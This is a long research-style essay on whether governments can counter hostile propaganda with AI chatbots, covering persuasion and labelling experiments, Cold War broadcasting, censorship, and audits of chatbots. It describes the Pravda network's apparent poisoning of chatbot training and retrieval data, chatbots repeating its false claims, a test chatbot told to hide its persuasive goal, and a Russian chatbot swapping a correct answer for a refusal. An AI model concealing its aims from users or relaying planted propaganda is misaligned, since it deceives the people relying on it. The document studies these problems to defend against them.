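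A calculation shows the combined effect of these losses. Suppose a million people believe a hostile story and, to invent a figure, 2 per cent of them complete a conversation with a government's chatbot. If belief falls by 11 points among those who do, the average across the million falls by only 0.22 points. If 40 per cent of that change lasts a month, as it did for British political opinions, the average is then down by about 0.09 points. Raising participation from 2 to 4 per cent would double that figure. Making the AI twice as persuasive would do the same, but none of the changes in the British experiments came close to that.

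## Will people trust a state that speaks through AI?

University researchers ran the chatbots in these experiments, but a government's chatbot would have a sponsor with its own interests. People might believe what they read and still distrust the government. Even people who trust the government might doubt a text once they learn that software wrote it.

### What a label changes

Researchers usually test trust in AI-written text by giving everyone the same text and telling only some of them that AI wrote it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a mid-2024 experiment in which 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half of them saw a line at the end stating that ChatGPT had generated it. Those readers rated the article slightly less accurate and were slightly less interested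 in learning more, but they supported the policy just as much as the others. The penalty was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so it may shrink as people become familiar with the technology.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, measured the opinions of 1,601 Americans before and after they read a message about a little-discussed policy. Some believed an expert AI model had written it, and others believed a human policy expert had. Opinions moved by 9.7 points on average, and the differences between the labels were small enough to be due to chance.

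In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) repeated the test with a live chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Among 1,500 British adults, it moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. At least 98 per cent of people in every group in this experiment already knew they were, so the label gave them little new information.

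Other studies have found larger penalties. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes readers who liked AI-written vaccine messages less when they knew the source than when the same messages were attributed to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. People who know that AI wrote a text often rate it lower, yet it may change their opinions about as much as it would if they didn't know.

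Labels identifying government sources have also had weak effects. In *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025) tested the grey "state-affiliated media" tag that Twitter used in 2022 on 2,555 Americans. The tag changed neither belief in false tweets nor trust in the outlet, probably because fewer than a third of participants could recall it. But knowing who the sponsor is may not help much either. In *Questioning More*, Carter and Carter (2021) found that material from the Russian broadcaster RT made Americans 10 to 20 points more willing to see their country give up its leading role in the world, even when they knew Russia paid for it.

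*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, reports the closest test of both labels together. In December 2024, the researchers showed 1,500 Americans four real CDC posts on topics such as strep throat and hearing loss. Some participants saw a badge stating that AI had generated or edited the posts. Others learned only afterwards that, according to news reports, the CDC had used AI and chosen not to disclose it.

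| Label | Tested by | Trust in the message | Change of opinion | Trust in the sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | Wang and colleagues | 0.16 lower on a 5-point scale | No clear effect | Not measured |
| AI-made | Gallegos and colleagues | No clear effect | No clear effect | Not measured |
| Government-made | Betzer and colleagues | No clear effect | Not measured | No clear effect |
| Both, shown with the posts | Long and colleagues | 0.18 lower on a 7-point scale | Not measured | Little change |
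| Both, revealed afterwards | Long and colleagues | Rated before the news | Not measured | 0.50 lower than with early disclosure |

An early label made the message somewhat less credible but barely affected the CDC's reputation, while late discovery damaged that reputation. Long and colleagues' model also implies that seeing the badge lowered scores by about three percentage points on a quiz where people got 79 per cent right. They report this as retaining 17 per cent less information, but 17 per cent is the fall in the odds of a right answer.

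### What AI can copy from the radio stations

Radio Liberty seems to have won over sceptical listeners by reporting American failures. An AI system can also present both sides, but there is little evidence that this helps. Wang and colleagues wrote two versions of their article, one listing only the benefits of a basic income and one adding costs such as inflation. The AI label reduced perceived accuracy by about the same amount in both. This was a mild test of candour, because the article's supposed author risked nothing by mentioning inflation. A stricter test would measure whether people come to trust a state chatbot that speaks frankly about its own government's scandals.

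An ordinary LLM will discuss Watergate if asked, because its training text covers the subject at length, and a government would have to intervene to stop it. But an LLM can only repeat bad news that journalists have already uncovered, so a state that replaces its newsrooms with a chatbot will slowly run out of candid news to report.

It is easier to get a calm tone from an LLM than from émigré broadcasters. Boris Shub had to argue Radio Liberty's émigrés out of their invective, whereas an LLM writes soberly unless told otherwise. Gallegos and colleagues note that readers in earlier studies described AI-written messages as logical and evidence-based, and human ones as more vivid and personal. Some people take the AI's manner for naivety. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts of the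 2024 conversations in which an AI argued with conspiracy believers. One participant told the AI that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Another objected to its reliance on official government sources, an objection that a government's own chatbot would face more often.

The evidence is mixed on whether local voices are more persuasive. In *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of the TikTok app and had over 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds contained real videos by influencers who praised China. These videos raised opinions of China, and Chinese influencers did about as well as American and European ones. However, an earlier study found that people were more easily persuaded by someone of their own nationality. The Soviet ratings suggested that local voices made a station more relevant rather than more believable.

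An LLM can imitate the way local people speak at almost no cost, but the émigrés at Radio Liberty had actually lived in the Soviet Union. A government that posts its messages through an invented neighbour is using black propaganda, which misrepresents its source.

### Independence and hidden sponsors

Naming the government behind a message does not always reduce trust in it. Betzer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tao and Horiuchi, who found that people rated posts from democracies' state media as more accurate when the posts carried a state-media tag. Tags for authoritarian countries made no difference. People seem to consider which state is speaking, and perhaps how much independence it gives its broadcasters. BBC listeners could judge that independence from the bulletins, but chatbot users cannot see the instructions behind the chatbot.

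The TikTok experiment cannot separate the effect of hiding the sponsor from the effect of the message. Each extra minute of influencer videos raised favourability towards China by 0.1 on a four-point scale, while each extra minute of Chinese state media lowered it by 0.05. But the influencers mostly showed modern cities and electric cars, while the least successful state videos showed officials criticising the United States. Two of the same researchers had earlier found that Chinese state television improved views of China's system across 19 countries.

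Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured the gain from concealment more cleanly. Before the conversation, a third group in their experiment saw a card with the chatbot's real instructions, which were to argue for the policy, use facts and evidence, and not reveal the goal. Opinion in this group shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups, which used the same chatbot. This group also found the conversation more manipulative, thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. An honest government might lose less persuasive effect by disclosing its instructions, because they would not include an order to hide anything, but the experiment did not test the effect of that order separately.

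The CDC experiment allows a rough estimate of when a government would benefit from hiding its AI use. Saying nothing made a message about 0.16 points more credible than early disclosure did, but discovery reduced trust in the agency by 0.50 points. If a government valued both kinds of point equally, hiding AI use would benefit it only if the chance of discovery were below about a third (0.16 divided by 0.50). The risk grows with the number of campaigns. If each of 20 covert campaigns has a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 64 per cent, and exposure also damages the government's honest messages.

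The chance of exposure is probably higher now than it was for the CIA, which funded Radio Free Europe for some 17 years before the press exposed it. AI companies can read what operators type into their models, and they publish what they find. Israel's chatbot contract became public under American lobbying law, and someone leaked Rubio's cable to Reuters. Exposure did little visible harm to Radio Free Europe, whose listeners could check much of what it broadcast. A government that few people believe has little to lose by hiding its role, which may be why Russia does it so often, but Britain would be putting the BBC's reputation at serious risk.

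### A record that nobody else can see

Researchers cannot easily use an experiment lasting minutes to test a reputation built over decades. Shen, Shoenberger and colleagues come closest in *Effects of state-sponsored political posts on perceived credibility and persuasion*. Their participants rated political posts by state-controlled media as less credible than posts by a non-governmental organisation, but the gap shrank after a delay, much as the advantage of trusted sources did in Hovland and Weiss's experiment.

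A radio station built its reputation in public. When it made a mistake, all its listeners heard it, Soviet monitors wrote it down, and the station could correct it the next day for much the same audience. Wardle and colleagues stress that a chatbot behaves very differently. Its operators usually write only a paragraph or so of instructions, and the model generates the rest from patterns it has learned, so no two conversations are alike and nobody can predict them.

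On average, the versions of the AI tested in the British persuasion experiments made about 0.9 inaccurate claims per conversation. At that rate, a government's AI would make about 90,000 inaccurate claims in 100,000 conversations, many of them to only one person. The government could not correct these with an announcement, because most of the public would never have heard them. It would have to find the person who heard each one, which means keeping records of who asked what.

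A hostile state can question a government's chatbot until it gets a single bad answer and publish a screenshot of it, or simply forge a screenshot. Unless the government has kept a record of the chatbot's answers, it cannot show whether a screenshot is real. The chatbot may also give contradictory answers to two people who then compare them, or its answers may change overnight when the supplier updates the model. Ukraine's AI spokeswoman avoids most of these problems by reading only what people have written for her, but she cannot answer questions.

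### When an opponent copies the fact-check

Correcting a false story usually reduces belief in it. In the Twitter experiment, a label stating that fact-checkers had found a tweet false lowered belief in it from 1.92 to 1.73 on a four-point scale. This gives propagandists a reason to imitate fact-checks. Russian television has had programmes called *Anti-Fake* and *Stop Fake*, and a network of Telegram channels called War on Fakes dismisses reports of Russian war crimes as fabrications.

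In autumn 2023, researchers tested such "fact-checks" in an online experiment with 2,949 people in Russia, having preregistered their hypotheses and methods. Participants read a news story about a missile attack in Ukraine or inflation in Russia, written to favour or criticise the Russian government. Some then read a post that called the story fake. The posts defending the government copied the style of War on Fakes, and the others copied that of an independent Russian fact-checker.

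Both kinds of debunking post lowered the credibility of the story, on average by about a quarter of a point on a four-point scale. The pro-government post about the missile attack lowered it most, by 0.47 points, about twice as much as any other. General trust in the media did not change.

The posts also made critics of the government, but not other people, more likely to agree that the war was too complicated to say who was to blame. Among people critical of Vladimir Putin, agreement rose by 0.36 on a scale from −2 to 2. The researchers suspect that uncertainty gives critics an excuse to avoid a dangerous judgement, but they did not test this.

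The participants were more urban and better educated than Russians in general, and the news channel was fictional, so readers could not judge it by its reputation. The experiment also did not involve AI. The results still suggest that a government cannot rely on the look of a rebuttal to make it convincing. An opponent with an LLM can answer each genuine fact-check with a false one, complete with pictures and links, and persuade some readers that the truth is unknowable. AI labels may not help readers tell genuine fact-checks from false ones. The Debrief reported an experiment with over 400 people in which such labels made false science posts more believable and correct ones less so.

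### Might people prefer a machine to an official?

People who distrust politicians may find software less partisan. Long and colleagues cite 2023 work by Chung and others suggesting that people may see AI as less biased on controversial issues. Their own study found no such advantage, but it was about strep throat, which is hardly a controversial topic. Wardle and colleagues argue that users differ widely in how they see chatbots. Some imagine that a chatbot draws on all available knowledge, while others think its answers are scripted corporate messaging.

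A better argument for using AI is that a government can bind it with rules and outsiders can test whether it follows them. Its operators could require it to cite a source for every factual claim and to answer questions about its own government's failures. Testers could then ask it the same question a thousand times in 30 languages. Nobody could test a Voice of America newsroom that way, and much of what historians know about political pressure there comes from people who worked in it.

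The weakness is that whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can change them. The USIA officer who cleared the Voice of America's items on Cuba in 1962 had to do so in front of its journalists. One new sentence in a chatbot's instructions could have the same effect, with no journalists to object or resign. Any impression of neutrality would then mislead people, and they might stop seeing the chatbot as neutral once they learned who writes its instructions, as the fall in persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group suggests.

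### What an editorial firewall would have to contain

A state chatbot would need a body like the board that separated Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty from the State Department. That body would have to control the chatbot's instructions and the choice of model, since these shape its answers as editors shaped the broadcasts. Ministers could send the body corrections and complaints like anyone else. It should publish the instructions in full and log every change with its date, author and reason.

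Users should be told at the start that they are talking to an AI, which government pays for it and what its purpose is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such a statement is only as honest as the operator, and want the law to make it binding and open to audit. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a small experiment with 40 news readers, a detailed notice of AI use lowered trust but a one-line notice did not, although most readers said they preferred the detail. A one-line statement with a link to the AI's full instructions would keep the notice short and still offer the detail.

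The firewall would also need rules on content. The chatbot should cite sources that users can open, and state when nobody knows the answer. Its operators should not tune it for persuasion, because in the British experiments accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Outside auditors should test its candour with paired questions. They could ask 100 questions about a rival government's failures and 100 about comparable failures at home. If the chatbot gives full, sourced answers to 95 of the first set and 60 of the second, it is biased towards its sponsor, regardless of its charter.

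Keeping a public record is harder, because a conversation may reveal someone's politics. In Russia, where the authorities have declared RFE/RL undesirable, a stored chat could put the user in danger. Wardle and colleagues want researchers to share prompts and transcripts but warn of risks to the privacy of the people in them. As a compromise, operators could attach a code to each answer so that anyone can check whether a screenshot is genuine, and publish corrections by subject without recording who asked. They would also have to keep conversations away from the officials who monitor hostile narratives, or the service would become a way of collecting people's opinions.

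Finally, the board needs protection. The board that protected the Voice of America's director could not help him after President Trump dismissed most of its members, and the appeals court did not rule until 20 months after the agency put him on leave. A chatbot's instructions can change in minutes, so its charter would need a safeguard that takes effect without a court ruling, such as a rule that the service stops answering political questions whenever its board lacks a quorum.

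## Can AI get a state's message to the people it wants to reach?

A charter requiring honesty has no effect if nobody hears the message. Western radio found a large Soviet audience because listeners had few other sources of uncensored news and many badly wanted it. The stations also controlled their own transmitters, so an engineer in Spain could send a programme to Moscow at a fixed hour without anyone in between deciding whether it was interesting enough to pass on.

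A government that posts on X or TikTok to reach people in an open society has none of these advantages. Its audience has more news than it can read and rarely looks for a foreign ministry's view. The platform's software selects the posts each user sees, mostly by predicting what that user will watch or react to. In a closed country, people may want outside news as much as Soviet listeners did, but the censor controls the cables that carry it.

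### Radio and TV Martí

Two American stations aimed at Cuba show that money and output achieve little without an audience. Radio Martí went on air in 1985 and TV Martí in 1990, to give Cubans the news that their government censored. The United States had spent more than $500 million on them by the time the Government Accountability Office published its audit, *Broadcasting To Cuba* (2009). The 2008 budget was about $34 million. Over $6 million of that paid for AeroMartí, two leased propeller planes that flew over American waters and beamed television at Havana for five hours an evening.

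In telephone surveys in 2003, 2005 and 2006, fewer than 2 per cent of Cubans surveyed said they had listened to Radio Martí in the past week. In 2008 it was fewer than 1 per cent. TV Martí never reached 1 per cent, and its audience did not grow after the planes began flying in 2006.

The surveys covered only homes with a listed telephone number, where about 17 per cent of Cuban adults lived, and some people may have been afraid to admit that they listened. But even if 10 per cent of all other adults had listened, the national figure would be under 9 per cent, far below Radio Free Europe's audience in Poland. In a 2007 survey of 382 Cubans who had recently arrived in the United States, 45 per cent said they had listened to Radio Martí in their last six months at home. But like the Soviet emigrants whom Radio Liberty questioned, they had chosen to leave and were probably more likely to listen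 than most Cubans.

Most observers blamed Cuban jamming, according to a 2010 staff report for the U.S. Senate. Jamming was easier for Cuba than for the Soviet Union, because Cuba could drown out Radio Martí's medium-wave signal by broadcasting on the same frequency at higher power. The stations' managers thought this worked well in Havana and other large cities but had little effect elsewhere. TV Martí was further limited in its early years because it was on air only between 3.30 and 6 in the morning, according to GAO's *TV Marti* (1992).

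Jamming is probably not the whole explanation. The satellite channels added later had no reported jamming, and the television audience still did not grow, although only people with a dish could use them. The stations also had stronger rivals than Radio Liberty did. GAO reported that over 90 per cent of those surveyed had watched Cuban national television in the past week, and that it was showing *The Sopranos* and *Grey's Anatomy* (passage highlighted by the blog Cuban Triangle, 2009). Senate staff also recorded complaints that the stations broadcast unconfirmed reports as news and used incendiary language, a fault that Radio Liberty had corrected in the 1950s.

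GAO recommended working out which transmission methods were worth their cost. It later recorded that the agency in charge had instead stopped the telephone surveys, and so lacked the figures to do this. The parent agency, USAGM (2024), put the stations' audience at 0.8 million without explaining how it had arrived at the number. Assuming Cuba had about 9 million adults in 2008, dividing budgets by audiences gives a rough cost per person.

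| Service | Annual budget | Audience | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martí, 2008 | $34 million | Under 180,000 a week | Over $190 |
| Martí, 2023–24 | $25 million | 800,000 | About $31 |
| All American foreign broadcasters, 2024 | $866.9 million | 427 million a week | About $2 |

The last row comes from USAGM's *Audience and Impact Overview 2025* (2025). Its figure is low largely because the agency's biggest audiences are in fairly open countries, led by Indonesia with 64.8 million people. The agency also worked with 738 radio and television networks that already had audiences. Martí spent $18.2 million of its 2008 budget on salaries, and AI might have saved much of that money without adding any listeners.

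### Posts are cheap and attention is not

Suppose a government uses an LLM to write 10,000 posts in a week, and each gets 50 views. The total of 500,000 views could overstate how many people read the posts, because a platform may count a view whenever a post appears on a screen, and the same people often see several posts from one campaign. The table compares these posts with a radio station that has the same number of weekly users. All the figures are invented.

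| | 10,000 posts | Weekly radio habit |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Contacts per person | 10 | 3 |
| Length of each contact | 2 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Time per person | 20 seconds | 1 hour |
| Total time | About 280 hours | 50,000 hours |

The station gets about 180 times as much of its audience's time. To match it, the government would need 1.8 million posts a week. An LLM could write them, but the government would also need enough accounts with followers, and the platform might notice and remove those accounts. Views per post would probably fall too, because the posts would compete with one another for the same users.

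Platforms also distribute attention unevenly, which averages hide. The Rybar tweets all came from a single prompt, but their view counts varied enormously with the size of the account. A campaign with one large account can reach more people than a campaign with thousands of small ones, and AI does not give a state a large account.

### What AI does add

AI helps most where little else is available, as in small languages. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state media articles from the web pages that developers use to train LLMs. State media from all countries combined made up 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages, 8.3 per cent of the Turkmen and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian, compared with 0.2 per cent of the Chinese. One publisher can therefore supply a noticeable share of what is written online in Uyghur. With an LLM, a broadcaster's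 few fluent editors could publish far more in such a language than they could alone. They would still have to catch mistranslations, which LLMs are likely to make more often in languages with little training text.

AI's speed also matters, given how long the Active Measures Working Group took to answer the AIDS rumour. Its ability to converse at any hour matters too, but only if people choose to start a conversation.

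No broadcaster appears to have published separate audience figures for its AI-translated output. USAGM reports its figures by country and region. Without a comparison between services with and without AI translation, the claim that AI widens a broadcaster's reach rests on the lower cost of the text.

### From jamming to blocking

Soviet jamming took thousands of transmitters and still left gaps in the countryside. By filtering traffic at internet providers, a censor can block a listed site across the whole country at once. It can also slow a service until videos stop loading. This leaves users unsure whether to blame the government or their network, whereas radio listeners could hear the jamming.

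Broadcasters respond with mirror sites (copies of a blocked site at addresses the censor has not yet listed) and with VPNs. A VPN makes an encrypted connection to a computer in another country, which fetches the page, so the local provider cannot see what the user is reading. Censors then search for the new addresses and the VPN servers. Radio stations similarly changed frequencies, but listeners could follow them without new software, whereas a VPN helps only people who have installed one.

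State-funded broadcasters still reach some people in countries that censor them. RFE/RL had a substantial audience in Russia in 2023, a year after the authorities forced out its Moscow bureau. USAGM's surveys from 2020 to 2024 put the weekly audience of all its broadcasters at 10.1 million in Russia and 12.2 million in Iran. It had no current figures for China. These totals include people who watched by satellite or found a clip on social media, so they do not measure how much mirrors and VPNs contributed. The Martí stations have a mobile app with tools for evading censorship, but USAGM's summary does not include the number of users.

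Evading a censor also makes an audience harder to count. GAO found that some Cubans reached the Martí website through foreign internet providers, so the station could not tell how many of its visitors were in Cuba. A VPN causes the same problem by making a reader in Moscow appear to be in Amsterdam.

Censors can also control which chatbots people use. Nilsson-Julien, in *Russia's war in Ukraine*, reports a January 2026 study in which the research project Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions on Russian propaganda themes. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, mostly gave pro-Kremlin answers in Russian. When asked in English whether the massacre of civilians at Bucha had been staged, Alice produced a correct answer and then replaced it with a refusal. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in two of its seven Russian answers (29 per cent).

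Western chatbots were more reliable, but Russians have trouble using them, partly because of European sanctions and regulation. A state that wanted to reach Russians through ChatGPT would first have to deal with barriers on its own side. A domestic chatbot also censors more effectively than radio jamming did in one respect. Listeners who heard noise knew that someone was hiding something, but a user of Alice may get a fluent answer and stop looking.

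### How a state's words get into a chatbot

Where people can use chatbots freely, they offer a way round the competition for attention, because someone who types a question is already interested in the answer. About one in ten Americans were getting news from chatbots in August 2025, according to a Pew survey cited in Andreyeva's *Taming the Machines*.

Web pages in a chatbot's training data can shape its answers months later, while pages it retrieves in a web search can affect them within hours of going online.

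The best evidence on training concerns ordinary state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that commercial chatbots described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. They link this to the Chinese state's control of what gets published in Chinese. Li and colleagues tested retrieval by giving a model one country's state media to draw on for questions about disputed territory. The model's answers moved towards that country's claims, most of all when the articles were in English and so meant for foreigners.

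Independent publishers have made it easier for a state's message to reach people through AI by telling AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. Li and colleagues think this is the main reason why outlets whose governments control their editorial content rose from 60 to 93 per cent of the state media pages in English web collections between 2024 and 2025. All state media together still made up only 0.19 per cent of English pages. In other languages, Russian state media had 6.2 million pages and American state media had 208,000. The American figure is probably too low, because the dataset lists RFE/RL under its English-language address and several of its services publish under others.

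### The Pravda network and the audits

LLM grooming is a deliberate attempt to use these routes. In February 2024 France's VIGINUM exposed 193 websites, now usually called the Pravda network, that republished pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The network had grown to nearly 300 sites by 2026, according to Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes*. The Decoder reported that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the articles were meant for AI systems, since hardly any people were reading them. That is a reasonable guess, but a badly run propaganda operation would also have few readers.

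NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether chatbots were repeating the articles' claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. The chatbots gave no answer 18 per cent of the time and corrected the claim 48 per cent of the time, according to Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*.

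A month later, researchers from Manchester and Bern got a much lower figure. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, repeating each question eight times per chatbot to allow for random variation. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent supported a false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. The questions that led to a Pravda site were all about narrow details that mainstream news had not covered. The researchers blame "data voids", subjects with so few reliable pages that a search finds unreliable ones. They argue that a network trying to exploit such gaps would concentrate on obscure stories, whereas Pravda copies everything.

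Later audits measured different things. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, tested four chatbots in five languages on the war in Ukraine and found that 18 per cent of 300 answers cited a source linked to the Russian state (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). In July 2026 the British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a fake human rights group under EU sanctions, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. Nilsson-Julien, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6 per cent of the answers treated the group's material as legitimate or endorsed it.

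The most encouraging result came in August 2026, when the American public broadcaster NPR, working with NewsGuard, tested six chatbots with 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% |
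| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Answers that supported a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Answers that cited a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Answers that cited any Russian state-linked source | 18% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Answers that treated a sanctioned group's claims as legitimate | 16.6% |
| NPR, August 2026 | Answers that did not fully correct a falsehood | About 25% |

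### Why the audits disagree

ISD's 18 per cent and NewsGuard's 33 per cent measure different things. ISD would count an answer that cites RT, the Russian state broadcaster, even if the answer contradicts it. Only two links in ISD's test led to the Pravda network, so its result provides almost no evidence about grooming.

The wording of questions also affects how often Russian sources appear in chatbots' answers. ISD found them in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions, 18 per cent for biased ones and 24 per cent for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. The headline figure is close to the average of the three, and would have been 11 per cent if ISD had asked only neutral questions. NewsGuard's 2024 audit included prompts explicitly meant to produce disinformation. Its 2025 audit probably did too, because 15 stories put to ten chatbots in three versions would give the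 450 answers it collected.

Alyukov and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's prompts, which allows a rough check. Those prompts produced 160 of their answers. Even if all 21 answers that supported a false claim came from them, the rate would be 13 per cent, well under half of NewsGuard's, so the rest of the gap must come from something other than those five questions. NewsGuard tested six more chatbots, and the researchers say it counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Nobody can settle the matter because NewsGuard did not publish its full list of prompts. The researchers' study rests on 13 questions asked on a single day, which is too few to show that grooming never works.

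The results also depend on which product is tested. OpenAI objected that Demos had used a retired model available only to developers, and the French company Mistral said that its finished assistant has checks that the raw model lacks. NPR tested the chatbots that people use, with web search switched on. It also chose stories that NewsGuard had already fact-checked, so a correction existed for the chatbots to find.

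Chatbots may have improved as well, but the audits cannot show by how much. In January 2026 NewsGuard's *Reports* put the rate of false claims on news topics in general at more than 28 per cent, not much lower than the year before.

NPR's most useful comparison was between AI tools and ordinary search engines, which many people would use instead. NPR counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often, though Google's corrected most of the falsehoods and Microsoft Bing's did not.

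### The first day of a false story

On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a young man accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct when Talarico was his teacher. The video was fake and probably AI-generated, and researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for staged whistleblowers. More than 850,000 people saw it within a day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were still repeating the accusation as fact. AI Overview's answer cited pages that did not mention the accusation.

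Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) exposed the video on 21 October, after the real former student had said he was not the man in it. NPR's test used stories up to seven months old, which is probably why its results look so much better. Andreyeva saw the same difference in a single chatbot. In November 2025 Perplexity confirmed a Pravda network story that investigators had found jewels from the Louvre at the home of an associate of Volodymyr Zelensky. When asked again a week later, it called the story an unverified rumour.

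Jessica Brandt argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that chatbots spread the Talarico accusation far more widely than a social media post could. Nobody has published how many people asked a chatbot about it, so the only known audience is the one on X. There is better evidence for her other point, that chatbots are most likely to repeat a claim before anyone has published a reliable answer to it.

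Governments can fill the gap that a false story would otherwise occupy by quickly publishing an accurate page, within hours, in each language where the story is spreading, and leaving it open to crawlers. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checks may greatly improve chatbots' answers once they enter the training data. A few pages are enough, and they don't need to be persuasive, but they must be the ones the chatbot finds. They won't reach people who never ask a chatbot about the story.

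The government still does not control the channel, because AI companies choose their sources. Some have begun to exclude propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers remove sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. ISD wants chatbot providers to block or label Russian state sources. But State Media Monitor, the database that Li and colleagues used to classify outlets, moved USAGM from "independent" to "state controlled" in 2025. A company that filtered out every outlet with that label would exclude both Voice of America and RT.

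## When does counter-messaging backfire, and does AI raise the risk?

Counter-messaging can backfire in four ways. People may believe a falsehood more firmly after hearing a correction. A rebuttal may carry the falsehood to people who had never heard it. An audience may act on a message in ways that put lives at risk. And a government that hid its role may lose trust when someone exposes it. Psychologists have mostly studied whether corrections strengthen false beliefs, which they rarely do. The gravest Cold War case, Hungary in 1956, concerns an audience taking dangerous action.

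### Does a correction strengthen the falsehood?

In 2005 and 2006 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave American students mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim, and some versions included a correction. One claim was that President Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. Among conservatives, 36 per cent of those who saw no correction agreed with the claim, compared with 67 per cent of those who saw one. They had seen a similar result in an earlier round on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who meet an unwelcome fact think up arguments against it and end up holding their old view more strongly.

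Each round had fewer than 200 participants, only some of them conservative, so the comparisons rested on small groups. The Iraq result did not reappear among conservatives as a whole in the second round. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose partisan issues, where backfire should be most likely, and found no backfire on any of them. The two pairs of researchers also jointly tested corrections of claims Donald Trump made in the 2016 campaign. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but they thought no worse of him.

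Part of the original backfire effect may have been noise. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues reported in 2022 that apparent backfire was most common on questions that people answered inconsistently when asked twice. When answers are inconsistent, some people will move towards the falsehood by chance, and a researcher who looks at enough small groups will find one where this looks like a reaction to the correction.

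Nyhan himself wrote in 2021 that backfire does not explain why false beliefs last. The effects of corrections fade, or the corrections never reach the people who believe the claim, while politicians and media keep repeating it. Few researchers now think governments should avoid correcting a falsehood for fear of entrenching it. The experiments in which LLMs argued with conspiracy believers fit this view, since average belief fell even among people who cared a great deal about the theory.

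The Cold War offers little evidence on whether counter-messaging backfires, because nobody surveyed the same people before and after an American rebuttal. West German television increased support for the East German regime, but it seems to have done so by entertaining viewers rather than by clumsily correcting propaganda.

### Can a tailored reply provoke people?

A correction that improves belief on average might still make some people angrier. The best test with AI concerns counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge a hateful post. *Generative AI May Backfire for Counterspeech* (Dominik Bär, Abdurahman Maarouf and Stefan Feuerriegel, 2024) reports a field experiment on X with 2,664 users who had posted hateful content. Some users received a reply that an LLM had written to fit their post, others received a fixed message, and a control group received nothing. Each reply either appealed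 to empathy or warned about the consequences of such behaviour. The outcomes were whether users deleted the post and how they wrote afterwards. The fixed warning reduced later hateful posting. The tailored replies did not, and some of the evidence suggested that they made users more toxic.

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The study used Llama 2, an older open model, to answer toxic comments in political forums on Reddit. It tested 36 set-ups that differed in the model's training and in the information it was given, which could include the preceding messages in the thread, ten of the commenter's earlier posts, or a summary of the commenter's style and interests. Crowdworkers rated a selection of the replies. Replies that drew on both the conversation and the commenter's past posts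 scored higher for persuasiveness than replies based on the toxic comment alone, but several other kinds of tailoring scored lower.

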